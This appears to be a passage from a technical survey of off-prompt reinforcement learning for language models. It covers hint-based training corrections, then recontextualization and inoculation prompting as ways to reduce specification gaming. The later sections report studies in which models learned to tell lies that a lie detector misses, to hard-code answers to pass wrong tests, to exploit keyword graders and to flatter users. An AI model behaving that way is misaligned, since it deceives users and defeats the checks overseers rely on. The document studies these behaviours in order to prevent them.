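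With exact weights, these extra successes don't change the average gradient, but they can make the estimate less noisy. The following calculation is an inference from the formulas, not a result in *Off-Context GRPO*. It assumes raw rewards, so that only successes contribute, and the same weight for every hinted success. A thousand unhinted attempts contain about one success with a weight of 1, while a thousand hinted attempts contain about 500 successes with a weight of 0.002 each. The weights add up to about 1 in both cases, but the variance of the hinted estimate is smaller by a factor of about $q/p$, or 500.

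The hint reduces variance less if it changes how the model succeeds. Suppose 90% of unhinted successes use method A and the rest use method B, while 99% of hinted successes use B. Hinted successes that use A then have a weight of 0.18 and those that use B have a weight of 0.0002, so the few that use A dominate the estimate. The reduction in variance falls from a factor of 500 to about 6. A hint therefore reduces variance most when it makes the kinds of solution the model already finds without it more common.

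The baseline matters even more. With $q$ as the baseline, each failure gets a weighted advantage of about −0.999. The gradients nearly cancel when averaged over many different failures, but not in a group of 16. If the gradients of individual right and wrong responses are about equally large, this noise makes the variance about 500 times larger than with unhinted attempts and raw rewards, instead of 500 times smaller. Much of the heavier penalty on failures is then noise. Subtracting $p$ instead would still make the variance about 250 times smaller. Song and colleagues' baseline for revised answers, the mean reward of the first answers, is an estimate of $p$.

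### What the training runs actually computed

In training, Agrawal and colleagues used token-level ratios instead of the whole-response weights in their proof. They also clipped the ratios at 0.8 and 1.2 and divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, neither of which the proof covers. They made only one update per batch, so only the hint's effect on a token's probability could trigger clipping.

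Setlur and colleagues also rejected whole-response weights as too noisy. They used clipped token ratios when they compared PrefixRL with training on complete stored solutions. Some ratios were around 0.001, and the gradient was noisy and eventually spiked. PrefixRL had larger gradients with less variance. Stored solutions are a harder test than answers the current model has just written with a hint, so this result doesn't show that OC-GRPO would be equally unstable.

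A multi-step problem shows how far token ratios depart from the exact correction. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *BREAD* that a model which gets each of $T$ steps right with probability $\varepsilon$ solves the whole problem with probability $\varepsilon^T$. With three steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this probability is $p=0.001$. If a hint reveals the first two steps and the model always writes them out correctly, it succeeds with probability 0.1. If each step is treated as one token, the gradients on the correct choice's logit under $x$ are as follows.

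| Update | First step | Third step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, or exact weights with raw rewards | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Token ratios, centred rewards | 0 | 0.09 |
| Token ratios, centred rewards, clip at 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.0081 | 0.09 |

Given the first two steps, the third is equally likely with and without the hint, so its token ratio is 1. The update trains the third step 100 times as strongly as exact correction would. This training is useful because raising the third step's success rate to 0.9 would raise the unhinted success rate from 0.001 to 0.009. The matched ratio would train the third step in the same way.

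All answers share the first step, which has a ratio of 0.1. Without clipping, this step's gradients cancel across answers. Clipping removes the gradients from failed answers, so the rest no longer cancel, as with the shared opening phrase discussed earlier. In this example, OC-GRPO's extra signal comes from the parts of the correction that token ratios and clipping leave out.

Measurements on agents suggest that real hints often affect only a few points in a solution. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave models written instructions for tasks in software environments and measured how much the instruction raised the probability of each action. In 78% of successful attempts on tasks that the untrained model could not solve, exactly one turn accounted for at least 20% of the instruction's total effect, and no attempt had more than three such turns.

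Su and colleagues keep the instruction in the prompt for the update, so they use the matched ratio. They show that a small update on a successful attempt also makes that attempt more likely without the instruction if the gradients under the two prompts point in broadly the same direction. This was true of most successful attempts, and nearly all of the gain came from turns that the instruction had not determined. A token-level cross-prompt ratio also gives nearly full weight to those turns. Training with either ratio may therefore teach the model largely the same things, and it teaches little about the decisive step that the hint supplied.

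Agrawal and colleagues bound the second moment of one token's context ratio by $e^{2n\eta}$, where $n$ is the length of the hint and $\eta$ is the most that one hint token can change the log-probability. If $\eta$ is 0.01, the bound grows from about 7 for a hint of 100 tokens to about 22,000 for one of 500. They expect $\eta$ to be small, but a single word, such as the name of the right theorem, could change some probabilities by much more than 1%. For a whole response of $T$ tokens, the same assumption gives a bound of $e^{2n\eta T}$.

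### Results on problems the model had failed 64 times

For their main experiment, Agrawal and colleagues took the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and kept the 595 that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all 64 attempts. They prepared hints from the first 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the reference solution. For each problem, they used the shortest hint with which the model succeeded at least once in eight attempts. OC-GRPO-Fixed chooses the hints before training and trains on both the hinted and unhinted versions of every problem. At each step, OC-GRPO-Adaptive tries the problem first without a hint, then with increasingly long hints until an answer is correct.

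Agrawal and colleagues reimplemented three comparison methods, POPE, PrefixRL and BREAD, on the same problems and hints. All three use the matched ratio, and BREAD also looks for a suitable solution opening during training. All runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The table gives Pass@1, the accuracy of a single answer, averaged over three random seeds for the trained models. No test included hints.

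| Method | Training problems | AIME 1983–2026 | Gaokao2023 | OmniMath | Average of the three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.7% | 16.8% | 44.2% | 19.5% | 26.8% |
| GRPO | 1.0% | 17.5% | 44.0% | 22.0% | 27.8% |
| PrefixRL | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.9% | 22.6% | 28.4% |
| BREAD | 5.7% | 19.3% | 46.0% | 23.3% | 29.5% |
| POPE | 6.8% | 18.7% | 48.9% | 23.2% | 30.3% |
| OC-GRPO-Adaptive | 2.5% | 18.0% | 50.5% | 23.9% | 30.8% |
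| OC-GRPO-Fixed | 6.2% | 19.1% | 51.6% | 24.3% | 31.7% |

The untrained model solved the training problems 0.7% of the time in new attempts, so $p$ was small but not zero. If half of the hinted attempts succeeded, exact weights on the successes would average about 0.014. OC-GRPO-Fixed still raised accuracy on these problems to 6.2%, almost as much as POPE did without any correction. This fits the three-step example, in which token ratios preserve most of the hinted signal.

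The 3.9-point gain over GRPO is fairly large, but the 1.4-point lead over POPE is uncertain. About two thirds of that lead comes from Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese college entrance exam questions, where both methods' scores had a standard deviation of more than 2 points across seeds. With 16 attempts per problem, the two methods tied at 51.4%.

The prompt may also have put POPE at a disadvantage. When the hint is a partial solution, OC-GRPO's prompt includes an instruction not to repeat, copy or paraphrase it. Qu and colleagues had found that a very similar instruction reduces transfer to the problem without a hint. If the reimplemented POPE used this prompt, its score understates how well the matched ratio can perform.

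The fixed version's lead over the adaptive one may come simply from training on more prompts in each pass through the data, rather than from the choice of hints. The fixed version includes every problem twice, for a total of 1,190 prompts, while the adaptive version trains on 595.

### Smaller models and other kinds of hint

Agrawal and colleagues repeated the experiment with two smaller models, using one seed for each. These are the average test scores.

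| Method | 3 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 23.5% | 17.6% |
| PrefixRL | 23.4% | 16.4% |
| BREAD | 22.7% | 17.5% |
| POPE | 24.0% | 17.9% |
| OC-GRPO-Adaptive | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| OC-GRPO-Fixed | 25.2% | 19.4% |

They conclude that small models are less able to transfer skills from problems with hints to problems without them, so the correction matters more for these models. PrefixRL and BREAD did fall below GRPO, but POPE stayed slightly above it at both sizes. The fixed version led POPE by 1.2 points at 3 billion parameters and 1.5 points at 1.5 billion, about the same as its 1.4-point lead at 7 billion. About four fifths of its gain over GRPO on the smaller models came from Gaokao2023, the test whose results varied most between seeds at 7 billion parameters.

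At 3 billion parameters, OC-GRPO-Fixed reached only 1.3% accuracy on the training problems, compared with 1.0% for GRPO and 6.1% for POPE. The correction seems to have removed most of the signal from the hard problems, as the theory predicts when $p$ is near zero. The model still had the best average test score, so that gain probably did not come from learning to solve the problems the hints were written for.

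Replacing the solution openings with written hints gave weaker results at 7 billion parameters. These hints ranged from comments on a failed attempt to a paraphrase of the full solution. Averaged over five tests, GRPO scored 28.3%, fixed hints 28.0% and adaptive hints 29.7%. Adaptive hints from a frontier model scored 29.3%, so a stronger hint writer did not help. In the main experiment, by contrast, the fixed version scored higher than the adaptive one.

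These scores come from each run's best checkpoint rather than its last, which makes them hard to compare with the main results. Even the untrained model's Gaokao2023 score differs between the two sets of results (44.2% and 42.0%), and by more than the average lead over POPE.

### Training without the correction

When Agrawal and colleagues left out the correction, the gradients grew early in training and the gap between the log-probabilities under the two prompts widened before the reward collapsed. OC-GRPO remained stable, which is the strongest evidence that its correction, though incomplete, helps.

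The Off-Context GRPO paper attributes the collapse to the mismatch between the prompts. Yet Song and colleagues trained stably on revised answers without importance weights, and LTE kept most of its gain with the update-prompt ratio. The instruction not to repeat the partial solution may explain part of the difference. It encourages answers that begin in the middle of an argument, which make little sense without the hint. Uncorrected training reinforces these openings at full strength, while the cross-prompt ratio gives little weight to their first tokens, which are unlikely without the hint. Repeating the run without the instruction would test this.

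### A separate weight for the whole response

*The Model Knows Another Way* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2026) keeps the correction but changes where it enters the objective. The method computes the context ratio for the whole response, limits its logarithm to a set range, and multiplies the advantage by the resulting ratio. The PPO clip then acts only on parameter drift, as it does when trainers correct for engine mismatch.

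The limits determine how much signal remains. With a lower limit of 0.1, for example, a successful rollout whose exact weight is 0.002 would have 50 times as much influence. This moves the update towards imitation, as the lower limit in CISPO does.

Off-Context GRPO also uses short instructions as hints, rather than solution openings. The instructions come from grouping the model's own solutions by method, and each covers one of five strategies that the model can already carry out. Such instructions are more likely to produce successes that resemble the model's unaided ones, the condition under which weighting reduces noise. A small additional term with the matched ratio trains the model to keep responding to the instructions.

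With the same average number of attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 34.6% on mathematics tests after GRPO, 34.9% after BREAD and 36.9% after this method. The gains over GRPO were 0.9 points at 3 billion parameters and 1.7 at 1.5 billion. On new problems that the untrained model had failed 16 times, the method solved 26% and GRPO solved 17%. Removing the matched-ratio term lowered final performance. The main ablations did not remove the whole-response weight, so the gains could come from the strategies and how the method distributes attempts among them.

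## Recontextualization: sampling with "be honest" and updating with "lie"

The hints, templates and critiques described so far help a model find answers that earn a reward. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) instead change the prompt because they expect the reward itself to be wrong in places. Their method, *recontextualization*, samples answers under an instruction against some misbehaviour, such as "be honest to the user", then updates the model as if those answers had followed an instruction that permits the misbehaviour, such as "lie to the user". The reward function stays the same, but the model should learn less of the misbehaviour that the reward mistakenly favours.

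### Why the two prompts oppose each other

A developer who knows that a reward is flawed would normally repair it, but this can be difficult. For example, reward models trained on human judgements learn to favour flattery, and there is no obvious way to collect judgements without that bias. Relabelling data is expensive. Unit tests reward any code that passes them, however narrow the solution. A developer who only vaguely suspects that the model will overfit to the evaluation criteria may not know how to relabel the data, but can still write two prompts.

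The method changes an ordinary training step in two places:

1. The trainer samples answers under the usual prompt or under one that discourages the misbehaviour.
2. The reward function scores the answers as usual.
3. The trainer replaces the prompt with a more permissive one, computes the loss on the same answers and updates the model.

The update prompt only has to be more permissive than the sampling prompt. A trainer can therefore sample with "be honest" and update with "lie", sample with a neutral prompt and update with "lie", or sample with "be honest" and update with a neutral prompt. The last option is context distillation with a reward added.

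Azarbal and colleagues expect that rewarding a good answer will teach the model to behave well even when the prompt permits misbehavior, while rewarding a bad answer will teach it to misbehave only when the prompt permits it. In ordinary training with "be honest" in the prompt, a flawed reward can instead teach the model to lie right after a request for honesty.

All of this depends on leaving the change of prompt uncorrected, since an exact correction would cancel the effect of "be honest".

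### The lie-detector experiment

Azarbal and colleagues tested the method with GRPO in an environment from *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). Its dataset, DolusChat, has 65,000 examples. Each contains a system prompt with some facts, a user's question and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. An answer counts as deceptive if the earlier context directly contradicts it.

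Azarbal and colleagues based the reward on a lie detector, a simple classifier trained on 5% of the answers to recognise deception from the model's internal activations. The classifier labelled the remaining answers and detected 70% of the lies. Undetected lies received a score of 2, truthful answers 1 and detected lies −1. The researchers trained a reward model on comparisons between the scored answers and used its output as the reward in GRPO.

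A random lie scores 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.1 on average, well below the 1 for a truthful answer. Lying scores higher than honesty only if the policy can learn which lies the detector misses, and it can learn this only through the reward model. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), reward models that better captured the preference for undetected lies produced more deceptive policies, which supports this account.

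Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained for about 300 steps. The honest and lie prompts each added one sentence to the user's message, and the neutral prompt added nothing. After training, the model answered new questions under the neutral prompt, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers were deceptive. The results are averages over three training runs. The *ground-truth reward* is the reward model's score if the answer is truthful and zero if it is deceptive.

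Azarbal and colleagues compared recontextualization with standard training, which uses the same prompt for sampling and updating. They ran standard training with each of the three prompts. They also tried a stronger KL penalty, which subtracts from the objective a multiple of the KL divergence between the trained and original models. The usual multiple in these runs was 0.1.

Before training, the model lied in 11.2% of its answers. Standard training raised the rate by up to 48.6 percentage points. Sampling with "be honest" and updating on the neutral prompt lowered it by 1.7 points. Models trained with the two versions that updated with "lie" lied clearly more often than this, but all three versions of recontextualization earned more ground-truth reward than any standard run. A strong enough KL penalty also prevented the model from learning to deceive, but it kept the training reward lower.

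### What the clip contributed

The team later added a note to the post that casts doubt on this result. Their importance ratio had often fallen outside GRPO's clipping interval, which meant that many answers contributed nothing to the update. To test how much this mattered, they imposed the same skewed ratios on standard training, where the sampling and update prompts are identical, and separately ran recontextualization with random prompts. Both gave results comparable to those of the original method. The team now recommends a different ratio.

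The original ratio was probably the cross-prompt ratio, because only that ratio can start far outside the interval. The recommended one is probably the update-prompt ratio, which fits what the lead author, Azarbal, wrote in a later discussion. Azarbal said that the team recommends against importance sampling, and that without it, the update gets information about the sampling prompt only through the answer itself.

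If this reading is right, the clip also favoured the sampling prompt in the original runs, as in the two-response example, and so favoured honesty. Suppose the model lies 10% of the time after "be honest" and 90% of the time after "lie", each answer is one token, and the rewards are the detector-based scores. The table shows two groups of four answers sampled with "be honest". Each group has three truthful answers and one lie, which the detector misses in the first group and catches in the second.

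| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Cross-prompt ratio | Update with the clipped cross-prompt ratio | Update with the update-prompt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group: undetected lie | 2 | +1.73 | 9 | None | Reinforces the lie |
| First group: each truthful answer | 1 | −0.58 | 0.11 | None | Suppresses the truth |
| Second group: detected lie | −1 | −1.73 | 9 | Suppresses the lie, with a weight of 9 | Suppresses the lie |
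| Second group: each truthful answer | 1 | +0.58 | 0.11 | Reinforces the truth, with a weight of 0.11 | Reinforces the truth |

The clip removes the whole first group, where the reward favours lying, and keeps the second, where it favours honesty. This filtering could have reduced deception in the original runs even if the model learned nothing from the contrast between the prompts. The result with random prompts suggests that even this one-sided filtering was unnecessary. Random prompts should produce ratios that have little to do with honesty, so the clip would remove gradients for both lies and truthful answers, and the model would simply learn less from the flawed reward.

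The measured deception rates remain valid, but the experiment no longer shows that sampling with "be honest" and updating with "lie" caused the improvement. Standard training with skewed ratios has no contrast between prompts, and random prompts have no relevant contrast. The comparison with the KL penalty now shows that one way of restricting the updates reduced reward less than another, and a trainer could apply either without changing the prompt.

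The contrast may still have had some effect. According to another version of the note, the meaning of the prompts influenced the outcome even though random instructions could be effective. The figures given here come from the forum post and do not include the updated experiments reported in the team's paper.

The recommended ratio removes the confound, but it also removes the clip's accidental protection, so the update reinforces the undetected lie at full strength (last column of the table). Deception can still stay low because "be honest" can make undetected lies rarer in the samples, and because a habit of lying learned after "lie" may not spread to neutral prompts. Updating on the neutral prompt, which worked best in the original runs, can benefit only from the rarer lies, since any lie it reinforces becomes more likely on the neutral prompt itself.

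### When the reward is mostly right

Developers rarely know exactly how flawed their reward is. Azarbal and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a detector that caught 95% of lies. A better detector weakens the incentive to deceive. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* attributes this to the reward model, whose preference for deception is weaker when the detector catches more lies.

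| Training | Deception rate | Training reward | Ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Standard, neutral prompt | 4.4% | 1.97 | 1.90 |
| Sampled on the neutral prompt, updated with "lie" | 6.0% | 1.81 | 1.71 |

Both kinds of training made the model more honest, but standard training did better on every measure. The difference in deception is about 1.5 times its standard error and could be chance, while the difference in training reward is about 2.4 times its standard error and is less likely to be.

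Most of the lost ground-truth reward came from truthful answers scoring lower, not from extra lies. Dividing each ground-truth reward by the share of truthful answers gives the average score of a truthful answer. This is 1.99 after standard training and 1.82 after recontextualization, a difference that accounts for about five sixths of the gap. The recontextualized model had mainly learned less about what else the reward model preferred. These results were already in the original post, so the runs presumably used the original ratio. A clip that slowed all learning would produce this pattern, because the model would learn less deception from a bad reward and also improve less from a good one.

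According to the original post, training on answers sampled under another prompt might reduce performance, but recontextualization raised both the training reward and the ground-truth reward in the GRPO experiment. A commenter objected that the 95% detector gave the opposite result. In the commenter's view, off-policy data always has a downside, which is worth accepting only if standard training would have taught the model something bad. Developers who are unsure whether that would happen could therefore make their model worse by using the method.

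Azarbal replied that the team had not claimed that the method never hurts learning, only that it still let the reward rise substantially, and by more than a KL penalty strong enough to prevent the misbehaviour. This only partly answers the objection, because Azarbal concedes that the method can hurt learning when the reward is good. The clipping note weakens the reply further, since standard training with skewed ratios produced results comparable to recontextualization. A revised version of the post replaces the original statement about higher rewards with a warning that the regularising effect may inhibit learning on harder tasks.

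The commenter also suggested using a classifier that takes little compute to choose which prompts to recontextualize, so that most of the training would remain on-policy. Azarbal agreed that this could help, but said that misbehaviour that the reward doesn't detect may also be hard for a classifier to detect. Setting a very low threshold would catch more of it, but would also mean recontextualizing most of the data.

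### Experiments without an importance ratio

In three other experiments, the trainer selected answers instead of weighting them. The model wrote answers under the sampling prompt. The trainer kept the ones with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model to write them under the update prompt. This objective has no importance ratio or clipping, so the clipping note doesn't apply to these results.

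The first experiment used School of Reward Hacks, a set of tasks whose prompts describe an easily gamed scoring method, such as counting keywords. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers to each task, and the trainer kept the highest-scoring one. A language model then rated the trained model's answers from 0 to 10 for how much they exploited the scoring method.

Exploitation increased whenever the sampling and update prompts were the same, even if both discouraged it. Sampling with a prompt that discouraged exploitation and updating with one that encouraged it lowered the exploitation rating by 0.34 points from its level before training, and answer quality remained high. The reverse, encouraging exploitation during sampling but not in the update, raised the rating by 1.3 to 1.85 points, depending on the test prompt.

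The meaning of the update prompt mattered in this experiment. When the sampling prompt was neutral, updating with an irrelevant instruction or one against exploitation did not work. A general instruction to overfit to the evaluation criteria worked better than a description of the particular trick each task allowed. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that developers may not need to predict the exact misbehaviour. Unlike the lie-detector experiment, this one provides evidence that irrelevant instructions fail, although Azarbal later mentioned that irrelevant prompts had an effect in a couple of recontextualization settings.

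The second experiment used short Python problems. The prompt included three test cases, the first of which was always wrong, and the reward was the number of tests passed. A program could earn full reward only by satisfying the wrong test, for example by treating that input as a special case. Standard training raised the share of such programs to as much as 33%. When the model was sampled with an instruction to write general solutions and updated with an instruction to do anything to pass the tests, the share was about 11%, and more than 53% of the programs were correct.

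Recontextualization also improved the model's behaviour in this experiment when the trainer sampled one program per problem and kept it regardless of its score. The reward then has no influence, so the model learns only from the text it wrote under the stricter instruction. At least part of the method's benefit therefore comes from imitation, as in context distillation.

GRPO might pass on that part less effectively, because subtracting the group mean largely cancels the reinforcement of habits that all the answers share, whereas fine-tuning on selected answers reinforces them. Success in these experiments therefore does not guarantee that GRPO with the update-prompt ratio would work equally well.

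In the third experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base for three rounds with a reward that combined answer quality with a bonus for flattering the user. On questions that invite flattery, recontextualization matched standard training on answer quality and produced less flattery. Half of the training questions were ordinary requests that gave the model little opportunity to flatter, and recontextualizing these did not make the answers less helpful.

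Reversing the prompts can do harm. In separate work, sampling with encouragement to cheat and removing it for the update produced a model that cheated, even though the labels were perfect. Azarbal thinks suspicious reasoning in the sampled text probably passes the habit on to the model, perhaps along with subtler traces of the prompt. A reward based only on the final result cannot remove either. The same mechanism helps when the sampling prompt discourages misbehaviour, because the text then carries traces of that instruction.

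### The cost to instruction following

Recontextualization trains a model to give answers that don't fit the prompt. At the start of the lie-detector runs, about 25% of the sampled answers were deceptive, but an update with "lie" puts that instruction before all of them, including the honest ones. This could train the model not to follow instructions.

Azarbal and colleagues found signs of this on IFEval, the instruction-following test. In the lie-detector runs, accuracy started at 68%. It was around 65% after standard training, but fell to about 51% with the worst version of recontextualization. The drop occurred with the 70% detector but not with the 95% one.

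This drop also complicates the idea that the clip merely slowed learning. A model that had only learned less should have stayed closer to 68% than the standard runs did. One possible cause is that the ratios of penalised tokens have no upper limit. In the example above, the detected lie has nine times the weight it would have in ordinary training, and real ratios can be much larger. Azarbal and colleagues did not test this. Repeating the measurement with the update-prompt ratio would help separate the effect of the weights from the effect of training against the prompt.

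The losses were smaller in the experiments without a ratio. These are the scores from the flattery experiment, where AlpacaEval measures the general quality of answers.

| Sampling prompt | Update prompt | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the three rounds | | 60.1 | 23.3 |
| Neutral | Neutral | 57.6 | 31.8 |
| Against flattery | Neutral | 55.5 | 31.9 |
| Against flattery | For flattery | 55.4 | 30.0 |
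| Neutral | For flattery | 55.5 | 29.3 |

All three versions of recontextualization scored about two points lower on IFEval than standard training. One version updated on the neutral prompt, which contained no instruction about flattery for the answers to contradict, and its score dropped as much as the others. Training on answers that disobey the added instruction therefore can't fully explain the loss. On AlpacaEval, only the versions that updated with a prompt encouraging flattery scored lower than standard training.

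Recontextualized models are also less likely to misbehave when instructed to. When the test prompt included the instruction to lie, the original model lied about 88% of the time, the standard model about 97% and the recontextualized one about 80%. Developers may welcome this in a finished product, but it can be a problem when they want to provoke bad behaviour, for example to debug a training environment.

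### Inoculation prompting

A related method, *inoculation prompting*, also puts an instruction to misbehave in the training prompt, but without an instruction to behave well during sampling. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on existing examples of bad behaviour and added an explicit request for that behaviour to the prompts. For code that cheats on its tests, they added a request to hard-code the solution. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, did the same with a short system prompt. In both cases, the models showed less of the unwanted behaviour when the request was removed.

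In reinforcement learning, the inoculation prompt is normally present during both sampling and updating, so the ratio is matched and training is on-policy. Standard training with "lie" in the lie-detector experiment worked this way and did poorly. Azarbal attributes this to two opposing effects: the prompt ties lying to the instruction, but it also makes the model lie more often during sampling, so the reward has more lies to reinforce.

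Other results suggest that on-policy inoculation mainly affects where the misbehaviour appears. In *Countdown-Code*, for example, models cheated almost only when the prompt contained the sentence about the loophole. Azarbal describes a similar pattern in Anthropic's work on reward hacking, where the model kept cheating during training but did not become misaligned more broadly. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes the protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning as only partial. It also cites risk reports in which Anthropic describes using the technique to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

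*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, by Riché and Warncke, examines seven setups and argues that inoculation prompting is also confounded, because adding a prompt changes the difference between training and test conditions whatever the prompt means. A model can learn to behave badly only when a certain text is present. Alex Cloud, one of the researchers behind recontextualization, found that a random string worked about as well as a meaningful inoculation prompt in one case. The model was not generally misaligned without the string, but with it the model was more misaligned than if it had trained on the same data with no added prompt. A meaningless prompt can reproduce the benefit, as in the lie-detector experiment, so tests of inoculation prompting or recontextualization need one as a control.

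*Alex Mallen's Shortform* gives a reason to prefer the on-policy version. If a model cheats while its prompt permits cheating, the prompt probably caused it to. Reinforcing that answer is likely to strengthen the link between the prompt and the cheating, so the cheating should disappear when the prompt is removed. In recontextualization, the model cheated without encouragement, perhaps in a way that the permissive prompt would not have suggested. The update is therefore less likely to tie the cheating to that prompt, and may instead strengthen a general tendency to cheat.

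Azarbal first questioned how the update could differ between the two cases, since it does not use the sampling prompt. The reply was that the text itself differs. If the permissive prompt already favours one kind of cheating, training can increase that kind just by making the prompt more influential, but this doesn't work for a kind the prompt does not favour. Azarbal accepted this as a clear account of why on-policy inoculation might work better. Another participant added that a model that cheats after being told not to may write worse reasoning than one given permission, and that training would reinforce this reasoning too. No experiment has yet tested these arguments.

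As a compromise, Mallen suggests sampling without the permissive prompt but rejecting any answer that would be too unlikely with it. This masks whole answers based on their context ratio, similar to how P2O masks single tokens. A strict threshold would remove much of the behaviour that recontextualization tries to carry over, because honest answers are among the unlikely ones after "lie".
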